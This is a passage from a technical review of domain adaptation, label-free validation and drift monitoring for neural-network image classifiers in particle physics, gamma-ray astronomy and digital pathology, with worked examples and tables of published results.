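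Another approach leaves the measurement to a second network, the domain classifier, which tries to tell from the features whether an image is simulated or real. A network trained in this way is called a domain adversarial neural network, or DANN. Each training step works as follows:

1. A batch of images, half simulated and half real, passes through shared layers that compute the features.
2. The main classifier labels the simulated images, and the program calculates its error.
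3. The domain classifier assigns every image to a source, and the program calculates that error too.
4. The program adjusts the domain classifier to reduce its own error.
5. It adjusts the shared layers to reduce the main classifier's error and increase the domain classifier's error.

The last step needs only a small addition to ordinary training, a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the corrections that come back, so they make the sources harder to tell apart instead of easier.

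Ideally, the domain classifier does no better than guessing. In *Reducing model bias in a deep learning classifier*, Perdue, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) treat any other result as a sign that adaptation has failed. But a classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't prove that adaptation has succeeded, because it may be too weak to find a remaining difference.

### The Ben-David bound

The usual theoretical justification for these methods is a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it and show where it gives false comfort. Apart from a correction for the limited number of images, it says that

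target error ≤ source error + *D* + λ\*.

*Source error* is the share of simulated images that the classifier gets wrong, and *target error* is the same for real images.

*D* is the divergence. Take any two classifiers that the network could represent and count how often they disagree on simulated images and on real ones. *D* is the largest possible difference between those two rates. (Textbooks usually write it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)

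λ\* is the best joint error: the lowest possible sum of source error and target error for a single classifier.

To prove the bound, let *h* be the trained classifier and *h*\* the one with the lowest joint error. On real images, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on real images at most *D* more often than on simulated ones. On simulated images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, *D* is 3% and λ\* is 2%, the target error is at most 10%.

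Domain adaptation tries to reduce the source error and *D*, both of which researchers can estimate without labels for the real images. They can't estimate λ\* without those labels, but they can't safely ignore it either, because it depends on the features, and the same training that lowers *D* can raise λ\*.

### How perfect alignment can produce a useless classifier

Zhao and colleagues show this with a single number per image. Simulated readings lie between −1 and 0 and are signal if above −0.5. Real readings lie between 1 and 2 and are signal if below 1.5. The rule "signal is between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every reading from both sources correctly, so λ\* is zero.

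If the network adds 1 to negative readings and subtracts 1 from positive ones, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But signal is now in the upper half of the range in the simulation and the lower half in the real data. A classifier that is perfect on the simulation therefore gets every real image wrong, and λ\* rises from 0 to 1. Real training may not end up at this solution, but the penalty does not rule it out.

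Unequal class proportions cause a more common problem. For example, the single-number detector from earlier has signal centred on +1, background on −1, noise of 1 and a threshold of zero. The simulation contains equal numbers of signal and background events. The simplest form of adaptation shifts the real readings until their average matches the simulated average. MMD with a linear kernel measures this difference between averages.

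| Real detector | Share of signal in real data | Accuracy without adaptation | After matching the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings 1 too high | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 84% | 62% |
| All readings 1 too high | 10% | 55% | 62% |

With equal proportions, adaptation fully compensates for the offset. With 10% signal, it worsens a classifier that was working on a fault-free detector, because it corrects for the shortage of signal as if it were an offset. The last row shows a small gain, but correcting the offset directly would have restored 84%.

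A more sophisticated distance measure does not solve the problem. If the features are perfectly aligned, the classifier labels the same share of images as signal in both sets. When the true shares differ, its error rates on the two sets must add up to at least the difference. Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit using information theory. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that, when class proportions differ, better alignment means a worse joint error.

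Gamma-ray astronomy is an extreme case. In one simulated training set for LST-1, 59% of the images were gamma rays, while fewer than 1% of real images are. If a network made no errors on the simulation and its features had exactly the same distribution on simulated and real images, it would label 59% of real images as gamma rays, and nearly all of those labels would be wrong.

### MINERvA tests a wrong physics model

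In 2018, Perdue and colleagues used adversarial training in MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab. Their network classified images by which of 11 detector segments the neutrino had struck. The segments were five targets, made of materials such as carbon, iron and lead, and the regions around them.

The team was worried about errors in the simulated physics, not in the simulated detector. It compared three pairs of simulations:

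- neutrino beams with different energies
- struck nuclei with and without final-state interactions, in which newly made particles collide again before leaving the nucleus
- events with few particles and events with large cascades of particles

In each case, an ordinary network trained on one version and classified images from the other. The adversarial network also trained on unlabelled images from the other version.

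Changing the beam hardly affected the ordinary network. Training it on events with few particles and testing it on cascades also had little effect. Training it on images without final-state interactions lowered its accuracy on images that included them. The adversarial network recovered this loss and even outperformed a network trained with labels on the correct simulation.

Perdue and colleagues traced this surprising lead to the amount of data. The adversarial network was trained on 1.2 million labelled images and another 1.2 million unlabelled ones, twice as many in total as the network it outperformed. When they used only 1.2 million images, half labelled and half unlabelled, it no longer matched the network trained on the correct simulation. Unlabelled images can therefore help simply as extra training data, which makes it harder to attribute an improvement to alignment.

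The result was encouraging, but it provides little evidence about instrument artefacts because the simulated detector was the same throughout. The team also exaggerated the changes to the physics so that any effect would be visible, and tested only on simulations, where it could check the hidden labels afterwards.

### LST-1, from simulated noise to real sky

The LST-1 team first tried adaptation on an artefact it could control. In 2023, Dellaiera and colleagues added random noise averaging 0.4 photoelectrons per pixel to simulated images and removed the labels. They compared a DANN with two methods that penalise distance: DeepCORAL, which matches the correlations between features, and DeepJDOT, which uses optimal transport.

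All three methods improved on the unadapted network. They sometimes estimated the energy and direction of the gamma rays as well as if there had been no shift. Classification improved the least, and no method fully restored the separation of gamma rays from protons, even at the highest energies, where the flashes are bright.

A network trained with labels on the noisy images did as well on them as the original network did on clean ones, so the noise had not destroyed any information that mattered and this loss was recoverable. Adaptation did not recover all of it, even under favourable conditions, with a single known change and the same mix of particles in both sets.

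In 2024, Dellaiera and colleagues moved on to real observations of the Crab Nebula, two with moonlight and two without. Because real gamma rays are scarce, they also built a "conditional" DANN, whose domain classifier compares real images only with simulated protons.

Adaptation recovered part of the lost signal, and more under moonlight, where the mismatch was larger. But matching the simulated night-sky light, as described earlier, worked better. Adding adaptation to the matched simulation gave no further improvement and made the results more variable.

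One likely reason is that adding the right noise to the simulation gives the network correctly labelled images of noisy gamma rays, while adaptation gives it unlabelled noisy images, hardly any of which show gamma rays. With adaptation, the network therefore has to infer what a noisy gamma ray looks like.

In 2023, the team argued for adaptation because adjusting the simulation separately for every observation is hard. Training one network on several levels of sky light has since removed much of that difficulty. Grolleron and colleagues still called matching the simulation "the best option" in 2026. The direct comparison supporting this view covers only four observations of one source, so it doesn't prove that adaptation is useless on telescopes, but it is a good reason to try matching first.

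### Simulated galaxies and a real survey

In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain. They trained networks on 3,232 simulated galaxies and tested them on 6,416 real galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey that volunteers had sorted into spirals, ellipticals and irregulars. The two sets differed in blur, noise, background and galaxy selection.

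| Training | Accuracy on real galaxies | Average F1 of the three classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47% | 0.30 |
| Adversarial | 87% | – |
| Distance penalty with extra matching | 87% | 0.63 |

The features of the two sets were perfectly distinguishable before adaptation and almost indistinguishable afterwards. The team added a penalty on the simulated galaxies farthest from any real one, to reduce the risk of matching spirals with ellipticals. This targets the worst gaps, but because it uses no labels for the real galaxies, it can't guarantee that the real galaxy nearest to a simulated one belongs to the same class.

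The gain is probably real, since a 40-point rise is hard to explain by chance, but it may overstate the effect of alignment because the baseline was weak. Training without adaptation was unstable and stopped early. The average F1 is also much lower than the accuracy. F1 scores of 0.9 on two classes and near 0.1 on the third would give about the same average, and Brauer and colleagues name the rare irregular galaxies as the class that needs work. The 87% accuracy could therefore badly mislead anyone counting irregular galaxies.

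### Matching two versions of the same event

Contrastive pretraining avoids the danger of matching the wrong classes, because it compares two altered versions of one image instead of two whole collections. For an image *i* and its altered copy *j*, training minimises

−log [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/τ)].

Here *s* is the similarity of two feature vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every other image in the batch, including the copy. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains one unrelated image with a similarity of 0.2. If the copy has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.26. If the alteration lowers that similarity to 0.2, the loss rises to 0.69, so training favours features that the alteration does not change.

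Wilkinson and colleagues used this method for the five-particle task described earlier, with the same general alterations. The unsupervised version counts only copies of the same image as a match, while the supervised version also counts other images of the same kind of particle. After pretraining, the team froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features using labelled simulated images.

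The altered detectors were also the ones described earlier. Besides the gain and the pedestal voltage, the team varied two other voltages and the detection threshold with a standard deviation of 2%, and the amplifier's rise time and three kinds of noise with a standard deviation of 10%.

| Method | Accuracy, normal detector | Accuracy, altered detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with the same alterations | 87.3% | As low as 54% |
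| Supervised contrastive | 87.0% | 84.5% to 87.3% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | About 84% | 83.0% to 84.1% |
| DANN | 74% | 65.3% to 73.5% |

Supervised pretraining lost almost no performance on the normal detector and at most 3 points on the altered ones. It also needed no images from the altered detectors, unlike the DANN.

The DANN's poor score may be due more to the difficulty of training it than to the idea behind it. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the difficulty of adversarial training and a lack of varied examples from each altered detector. More images and tuning might have improved the score, but a physicist with unlabelled real data would have trouble knowing when the tuning was good enough.

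The team found a similar pattern in a simulated detector made of one-centimetre plastic cubes, in which light leaks from each cube into its neighbours. They trained models at one level of leakage and tested them at others. Supervised pretraining gave the best results except when the training data had no leakage, and the results of unsupervised pretraining hardly changed as the leakage varied.

The method still depends on which alterations are chosen. All of these tests used simulated detectors, so the method has yet to be shown to work on real neutrino images.

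### Translating the images instead

Adaptation usually has to be repeated for every network. A liquid-argon experiment may use dozens of programs to analyse its images. In *Unpaired Image Translation to Mitigate Domain Shift*, Huang, Torbunov and colleagues (2023) argue that adapting each program separately is impractical. They propose using one network to change the images instead, either making simulated images look real before training or making real images look simulated before analysis.

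No real image shows exactly the same particles as a simulated one, so the network has no correct translations to learn from. Huang and colleagues used methods based on CycleGAN, which trains one translator for each direction. Each translator learns to fool a separate network trained to distinguish translated images from genuine ones. An image translated there and back must also match the original.

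They tested this on two simulations of the same kinds of tracks. In the simple one, drifting charge affects only the nearest wire, while in the detailed one, which stood in for real data, it also affects neighbouring wires. The training images were unpaired, but each test image existed in both versions, so they could check every translation pixel by pixel.

UVCGAN, the best translator, reduced the error in the reconstructed charge by more than 80% when translating detailed images into simple ones. In another test, which involved regression rather than classification, networks estimated the total charge in detailed images. Training on translated images was nearly as good as training on detailed ones, with average relative errors of 21.6% and 21.1%, compared with 39% after training on simple images.

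Some translated tracks also had ragged edges or large errors in their bright centres, and some lacked the faint lobes that belong at their ends. The translators worked on tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, which did not always match where they met. These errors could harm a classifier that relies on the charge along a track or the shape of its end.

A greater risk is that a translator adds or removes particles. Suppose one translator turned every short track into a long one and vice versa, and the other reversed the change. The round trip would reproduce each image perfectly and the translated images could look entirely realistic, but the labels would be wrong, as in the swapped-halves example. Huang and colleagues mention an extra penalty for changing images that already belong to the target set, which makes such swaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

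The danger is greater when real and simulated images contain different proportions of each kind of event. If two-particle images are more common in the real data, for example, a translator can make its output harder to distinguish from real images by adding particles. The 2023 test could not reveal this problem because both of its simulations contained the same mix of tracks. Each image in the test also had only one correct translation, whereas real detectors add random noise, so one simulated image corresponds to many possible real ones.

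Translating simulated images is safer than translating real ones. A bad translation of a simulated training image makes the classifier worse but leaves the measured data intact. Translating real images into simulated ones could erase a rare kind of event from the data because the simulation never contained it.

### When nobody knows what changed

Adaptation is most attractive when physicists can't identify or simulate the fault. The LST-1 team hoped that adaptation would cope with fog and passing aircraft as well as stars and moonlight. Unlabelled real images contain all of these effects, in their true strengths and combinations. Brauer and colleagues got their 40-point gain without first working out how much of the mismatch came from blur, noise or selection.

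But someone who doesn't know what changed also can't tell whether alignment is the right correction, because it removes the effects of real changes in the objects as readily as those of instrument faults. If the real data contain a class that the simulation lacks, such as sparks in a gas-filled chamber, alignment pushes that class's features towards those of a known class, which could hide a fault or a discovery.

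Choosing the settings raises the same problem. Pandya and colleagues selected their final networks by adding the classification error on labelled images to the remaining difference in features. This needs no labels from the new instrument, but it corresponds to only two of the three terms in the Ben-David bound, so a network that swapped the classes on the new instrument's images would still score very well.

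Even a few real labels help a lot. If a classifier is right on 80% of 200 randomly chosen real images, the statistical uncertainty is about 3 points, which is enough to expose swapped classes or a fall from 84% to 62%. The labels can also be part of the training. *J-PAS* describes a classifier for stars, galaxies and quasars that learns from plentiful simulated data and then adapts with a small labelled set of real observations. The gains were largest for quasars, especially distant ones. (The input was the brightness of each object at many wavelengths, not an image.)

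For Cherenkov flashes, where no such labels exist, it is safer to match the simulation to the measured conditions first and try adaptation only on the remaining mismatch.

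## How can a classifier be tested on real images that nobody has labelled?

Simulated test images share the faults of simulated training images, so researchers need real images to test whether any of these remedies works on the real detector. When those images are unlabelled, researchers can use sets of events for which physics gives the proportions of each class, compare several measurements of the same object, or record the same object with several instruments. They can also label a few hundred images by hand.

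### Real events that look like the signal

The NEXT experiment in Spain searches for neutrinoless double beta decay, in which a xenon nucleus would emit two electrons and no neutrinos. Nobody has seen this decay, so there are no real examples to test a network on. The detector is a time projection chamber filled with xenon gas. An electron loses energy fastest just before it stops, which leaves a dense blob at the end of its track. The two electrons of the decay start from the same point, so their combined track has a blob at each end. Most background tracks come from single electrons and have only one blob.

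Kekic, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstration of background rejection using deep convolutional neural networks*, used a substitute for the missing signal. A thorium source near the detector emits gamma rays of 2,614.5 keV. Some of them turn into an electron and a positron (the electron's antiparticle), which also start from one point and leave two blobs. The positron then annihilates with another electron, producing two photons of 511 keV each. If both photons escape, the energy left in the gas is 2,614.5 − 2 × 511, or about 1,592 keV. These events form a peak at that energy, called the double-escape peak.

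Single electrons knocked loose by the same gamma rays have a smooth range of energies, and some fall under the peak. Nobody can tell which individual events are pairs and which are single electrons, but the shape of the energy spectrum gives the total of each. The team fitted a bell curve for the pairs and a falling exponential for the single electrons, then repeated the fit on the events that the network accepted. If the fits gave 1,000 pairs and 4,000 single electrons before the selection, and 650 pairs and 360 single electrons after it, the network would have kept 65% of the signal and 9% of the background.

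This only works if the network has no access to an event's total energy. Otherwise it could accept every event near 1,592 keV, whatever its shape. The team therefore divided every image by its total.

### Choosing the training without touching the peak

The team trained the network on about 500,000 simulated events. Real tracks differed from simulated ones in length, among other things, so during training the team randomly shifted and mirrored the simulated tracks, stretched each of the three axes separately, and varied the threshold below which the software ignores a sensor.

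To check whether this helped, the team used real data from the sidebands, two energy bands 100 keV wide that begin 45 keV to either side of the peak. It didn't use the peak itself because adjusting the training until the peak looked right would have meant the peak was no longer a fair test. The mixture of events in the sidebands is also known, so a robust network should respond to real and simulated sideband events in the same way.

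To compare the responses, the team took the 512 features that the network computes for each event and calculated the energy distance (a statistical term that has nothing to do with the particles' energy):

One measure of the difference between simulated and real events is twice the average distance between a simulated and a real event, minus both the average distance between two simulated events and the average distance between two real events.

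This has the same form as MMD, with distances in place of similarities, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The team then shuffled the simulated and real events into two random groups 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups were farther apart than the original ones. This happened in about 10% of the shuffles for the lower sideband and 20% for the upper one, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Without the random alterations, the distance was larger.

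Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small sample reveals only large differences. The team also used the test to help choose the final network, which makes the result look slightly too good.

The following table gives the results for the peak itself. The figure of merit in the last column measures how well the signal stands out from random fluctuations in the background. It is calculated from the shares of signal and background kept, in the same way as the quality factor for Cherenkov telescopes.

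| Test | Signal kept | Background kept | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, simulated events | 70% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Network, real events, same threshold | 65% | 9% | 2.21 |
| Earlier method without a network, real events | 72% | 21% | 1.58 |

The network clearly beat the earlier method on real data. But the near-perfect agreement in the last column is a little misleading, because the network kept 70% of the simulated signal and 5 percentage points less of the real signal. A search that assumed 70% for real data would underestimate the decay rate by about 7%.

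Kekic and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference. The random alterations don't cover effects that move energy from one part of a track to another. The fit also undercounts the pairs at strict thresholds, because some lie in a tail below the peak. Part of the 5 points may therefore be an error in the test rather than in the network.

### Is the gap the same for signal and background?

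The sideband method assumes that the mismatch between simulation and data is the same for all types of event. If it differs, a network could pass the test in the sidebands, which hold mostly background, and still fail on the signal. The team supports this assumption by pointing out that the mismatch in track length was similar over a wide range of energies, which suggests a fault in the simulated detector rather than in the simulated physics.

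That assumption is reasonable for an error that stretches all tracks alike, but less convincing for a fault that affects only dense charge. If the real sensors recorded blobs too weakly, a two-electron track could lose its second blob and look like background, while a single-electron track has no second blob to lose. In the peak data, the network kept somewhat less of both signal and background than in the simulation, which fits the assumption, but the test is rough because it relies on one peak with an imperfect fit.

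A better test uses a separate control sample for each type of event. XENONnT, a liquid-xenon detector built mainly to look for dark matter, can also search for neutrinoless double beta decay. *Enhancing Neutrinoless Double-Beta Decay Sensitivity of Liquid-Xenon Time Projection Chamber* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to distinguish events that deposit energy in one place, as this decay does, from gamma rays that scatter several times. The network's input is the light signal over time, not an image, but the testing method is the same. The team compared the network's scores for real and simulated events in three samples.

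| Control sample | Energy | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double beta decay, with two neutrinos | 980–1,080 keV | Signal |
| Gamma rays from thallium-208 | 2,550–2,650 keV | Background |
| Lead-212 decays that emit an electron and a gamma ray | 300–500 keV | A mixture absent from the training data |

In this detector, the share of events that passed the selection differed between data and simulation by at most 3% for both signal and background, and the team treats this as a systematic uncertainty. This is small compared with the roughly 40% gain in sensitivity that the team expects from the network. The main weakness is that the signal-like sample has less than half the energy of the decay the team is looking for, which would appear at 2,458 keV.

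NEXT's control sample has a similar limitation, since its pairs have an energy of 1.6 MeV and the decay would release 2.5 MeV. Kekic and colleagues expected the real signal to be easier to recognise, because tracks with more energy are longer at the same gas pressure.

*Demonstrating topological identification capabilities of the NEXT experiment at low pressure* (Waiton, Almazán and colleagues, 2026) has since used the double-escape peak in the larger NEXT-100 detector, so far with a simple cut on the energy of the weaker blob. The cut kept 76% of the signal and 15% of the background. The team could not compare the simulation with the data in detail, because the simulation doesn't yet include every effect of the low gas pressure, but they didn't need to, since the control sample measures the performance directly.

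But the sample doesn't represent the whole detector. The thorium source sits at the edge, and most of the events occur near it. Only about 9% of the events in the energy window pass the later quality cuts, which remove tracks that come close to the walls or break into pieces. A faulty sensor on the far side of the chamber would hardly affect the measured efficiency. (The Crab Nebula, which gamma-ray astronomers use as a reference source, likewise tests a telescope only under the conditions in which it was observed.)

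### One track on three wire planes

When a detector measures the same thing more than once, researchers can check the measurements against each other without a special sample. In SBND, all three wire planes should record the same charge for the same track. The network processes the first two planes and the traditional method still processes the third, so the third plane provides a reference that the network can't affect.

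Abratenko and colleagues compared the total charge that each real cosmic ray left on each of the first two planes with the charge it left on the third. If the network cut off 10% of every pulse on the first plane, the charge there would tend to be 10% too low. They found no significant bias, and the spread was about the same as with the traditional method. The network therefore does not seem to degrade ordinary tracks.

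This test would not detect an error common to all three planes. For example, charge lost to impurities during the drift is missing from every plane, so the three still agree. A total can also be correct when the network misses some real charge but adds a similar amount of noise.

The choice of particles also makes the test easier. The team used only particles longer than 10 centimetres that the software had matched on all three planes. This excludes short tracks and any track that the network erases completely on one plane. The published result also does not show steep tracks and particle showers separately, although the network improved most on these in simulations. Counting the tracks on the third plane that have no match on the other two would catch some of these failures.

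### The same slide on several scanners

A classifier can be tested without labels if the same sample can be imaged more than once. A tissue slide, for example, can be scanned on two scanners, and any difference between the images comes from the scanning because the tissue is the same. If a network gives the two images different labels for 8% of slides, at least one label is wrong each time, so its error rates on the two scanners must add up to at least 8%. This comparison isn't possible for a neutrino, which interacts only once.

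Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose in *SCORPION*. They scanned 48 slides on five scanners from four manufacturers and cut out ten matching regions per slide, which gave 480 regions and 2,400 images. When they plotted the brightness and colour of all the images together, the images from different scanners overlapped so much that the scanners seemed alike, because the variety of the tissue hid the differences between them. When they compared each image with the image of the same region from a reference scanner, most of the scanners separated clearly.

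Their test task was segmentation, in which a network marks cancer, the surrounding tissue and background. The score, from 0 to 100, is the overlap between the results from two scanners. Five scanners make ten pairs, and the team reports the average score and the worst. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of expert-labelled images, all from two scanner models.

| Training | Agreement, average pair | Agreement, worst pair | Overlap with expert labels |
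|---|---|---|---|
| No changes of colour or style | 84.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Random colour changes | 86.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Styles swapped between images | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Swapped styles and a penalty for inconsistent results | 90.3 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

Swapping styles raised agreement for the worst pair by more than 6 points but hardly changed the overlap with the expert labels. A laboratory that looked only at the labelled test would have seen almost no reason to prefer style swapping.

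However, a network's outputs can agree across paired images and still be wrong. A network that marks every image as background has perfect agreement. Ryu and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they made the penalty for inconsistency too strong. Agreement kept rising while the overlap with the expert labels fell. Paired images also can't reveal an error that all the scanners share.

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners and tested whether classifiers could recognise a mutation in the EGFR gene. They divided the spread of each specimen's six scores by the average score and found typical values of 0.32 to 0.45 for five widely used models. These values are hard to interpret because the scores can be positive or negative. Scores of 0.9 and 1.1 give a ratio of 0.1, but subtracting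 0.8 from both raises it to 0.5, although the difference between them is unchanged. It would be more useful to a hospital to count how many patients' results would change with the scanner.

Such changes can happen even when the AUC, the usual measure of performance, stays the same. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.1, the order of the patients and the AUC don't change, but a patient who scored 0.45 on the old scanner now exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, found this pattern across 14 models tested on 384 breast-cancer slides scanned on five devices. The AUC stayed largely similar from scanner to scanner, but the predicted probabilities shifted. Two of the devices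 were identical models, so the study also shows how much results vary between scanners of the same type.

Averaging can hide disagreement too. *UWarp* (2025) compared predictions for 50 breast slides on five scanners. The predictions agreed less for small patches than for whole slides, where the software takes the median of many patches. The patches with the largest disagreements tended to contain densely packed cells. A test should therefore compare predictions for whichever unit, patch or slide, the final decision depends on.

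Some paired images also don't show exactly the same cells. The PLISM dataset combines seven scanners with 13 ways of staining tissue. Scans of one stained section show the same cells, but each stain needs its own section, cut from the next layer of tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested whether networks could find the matching image among 256 candidates. Before any extra training, seven networks succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners, but only 56% to 83% across stains. Some of that gap is probably due to the different cells rather than the stain.

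### How many labels are enough?

A small set of hand-labelled images measures accuracy directly. If a classifier has accuracy *p* on *n* randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Labelled images | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points |

Five hundred labels are plenty to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%. Small changes are much harder to detect because both measurements have sampling error. With 800 labels from before a repair and 800 from after it, each accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 points, and their difference has a standard error of 1.5. A 3-point drop equals two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously, but if the true drop is 3 points, the measured drop will fall below that minimum about half the time. Detecting a true 3-point drop four times out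 of five takes nearly 1,600 labels in each set.

Paired images need far fewer labels, because one label serves both images and only the pairs where the network changes its answer affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the network is right only on the old scanner for 4.5% of slides and right only on the new one for 1.5%. The difference is again 3 points, but about 260 labelled pairs are enough to make that difference two standard errors, compared with 1,600 labels without pairing.

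Measuring efficiency takes more labelled images when signals are rare. If one image in 50 shows a signal, 500 random images contain about ten signals, and an efficiency of 90% is uncertain by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling only the images that the network selected gives a good estimate of purity, but someone has to search the rejected images to find out how many signals the network missed.

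The formula also assumes that errors are independent. The 480 regions in SCORPION come from only 48 slides, and a network that fails on one region of a badly stained slide will often fail on the others. If errors within a slide have a correlation of 0.3, the 480 regions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. The standard error at 90% accuracy is then 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.4.

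### When the labels are wrong

More labels do not help if they are biased, and the most common bias is probably that people prefer to label clear images. In the older quantum-dot study, a network trained on noisy simulations scored 25 points higher on ideal real images than on the full set of real images. *Mind the Gap* (2022) describes a set of skin-tumour slides recorded on five scanners. It excluded 6 of 50 specimens because at least one scan of each had severe artefacts. This is understandable in a study of normal scanner differences, but the remaining 44 specimens can't be used to test how a network performs on such scans.

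The same dataset has a second possible bias. The experts drew their outlines on images from one scanner, and software copied the outlines to images from the other four. Any detail that was hard to see on the first scanner is therefore missing or misplaced in all the labels, and a network that outlines it correctly on images from a better scanner gets a lower score.

Experts' labelling mistakes can make a network look worse or better than it is. If a network is right 95% of the time on a two-class task and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is only 90.5%. If the experts instead make the same mistakes as the network, its measured accuracy is 100%. Shared mistakes are a danger with instrument artefacts, which can fool people too, as noisy pads did in the GADGET II search.

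Hiding the network's answer from the experts prevents it from influencing them, and having two people label each image separately shows how often they disagree. Neither precaution helps if an artefact misleads everyone who looks at the image. The safest labels come from a measurement that doesn't rely on the image. For the lung-cancer specimens of Carloni and colleagues, genetic tests had already established which tumours carried the mutation, so a scanner fault could not have affected the labels.

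## How can a change be noticed and corrected while the instrument is running?

Control samples and hand-made labels show how well a classifier works on the detector as it was when those images were recorded. The detector keeps changing afterwards, and new labels may take months to arrive. In the meantime, the people running it have three questions to answer:

- Has the input changed?
- Does the change harm the classifier?
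- What needs correcting?

An instrument's images can change without making the classifier less accurate. When a telescope turns to a brighter part of the sky, its images change, but a network trained on several levels of sky brightness may work as well as before. If it does, nothing needs repair.

### Telling old images from new ones

One test for a changed input uses a second classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it in five steps:

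1. Label a set of old images 0 and an equal number of new images 1.
2. Shuffle them and hold some back.
3. Train a classifier to tell 0 from 1 on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-back images.
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%.

If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on *n* held-back images varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. For 1,000 images split equally between the two classes, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% is about three standard errors above chance, and guessing would reach it in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

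The chance of noticing a real change is approximately

Φ[(ε√*n* − *z*/2) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%, and *z* is 1.64 if the user accepts false alarms in 5% of tests. With 1,000 images, the test notices a change worth 55% accuracy 94% of the time, but one worth 52% only 35% of the time. With 10,000 images, the second figure rises to 99%.

The formula assumes independent images, but images taken in the same minute share their conditions, so the true uncertainty is larger. It's safer to hold back whole runs (continuous periods of data-taking) and to check how easily the classifier can tell two healthy runs apart.

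*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the method can't reuse its training images in the test, and that it loses sensitivity by counting only right and wrong answers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found an alternative that often works better. They compared the old and new distributions of the scores that the original classifier already produces for each class. With ten classes there are ten chances of a false alarm, so they made each comparison ten times stricter. The table shows how many artificial changes to two standard image collections each method detected.

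| New images | Comparing the classifier's scores | Training a second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

Comparing scores needs no further training, so any laboratory with a working classifier can start immediately. (Maximum mean discrepancy, the distance used in domain adaptation, can also serve as a test, but it was no better overall than these separate comparisons.)

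### Harmless changes and hidden ones

A test can clearly detect a change that doesn't harm the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 100 objects seen from one side and tested it on the same objects seen from the other. The tests easily detected the change, but the network's accuracy did not suffer. The researchers also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, in that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

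Two later papers also found, with other data, that drift does not always reduce performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four tabular datasets in which every standard drift detector separated old from new data well, although accuracy hardly fell. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) reports that performance sometimes improves when medical images drift.

Missing a real change is the more dangerous error. With 100 new images, comparing scores detected 64% of the changes that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Changes to rare signals are even harder to detect. If one image in 1,000 shows a signal, and a fault makes every signal unrecognisable but leaves the background unchanged, even a perfect second classifier could reach only 50.05% accuracy. It would take about nine million held-back images to put that three standard errors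 above chance, so the test would miss the fault.

As with the ageing sensor described earlier, detecting a change in what the images mean requires labels or outside knowledge, because no test on the images alone can detect it.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling a few of the images that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier fails on those, the change is probably harmful. This check took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images. Because the chosen images are the most unusual ones, accuracy on them can warn of a problem but doesn't estimate overall accuracy.

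Other methods monitor the model's errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for harmful shifts, which it defines as those that raise the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. *WATCH* (2025) runs one monitor on the predictions and another on the inputs alone. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have moved too far from the training data. If only the prediction monitor does, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

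### Flags for single images

A hospital may need to know whether to trust the classifier on one particular scan. One common method measures how far the scan's features lie from those of the training images. If *z* is the list of features, μ the average for one class and Σ the matrix describing how the features vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

The matrix makes the distance relative to normal variation. A deviation of 0.5 in a feature that usually varies by 0.1 therefore counts much more than a deviation of 2 in a feature that usually varies by 2. The software calculates the distance to each class and flags the image if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold.

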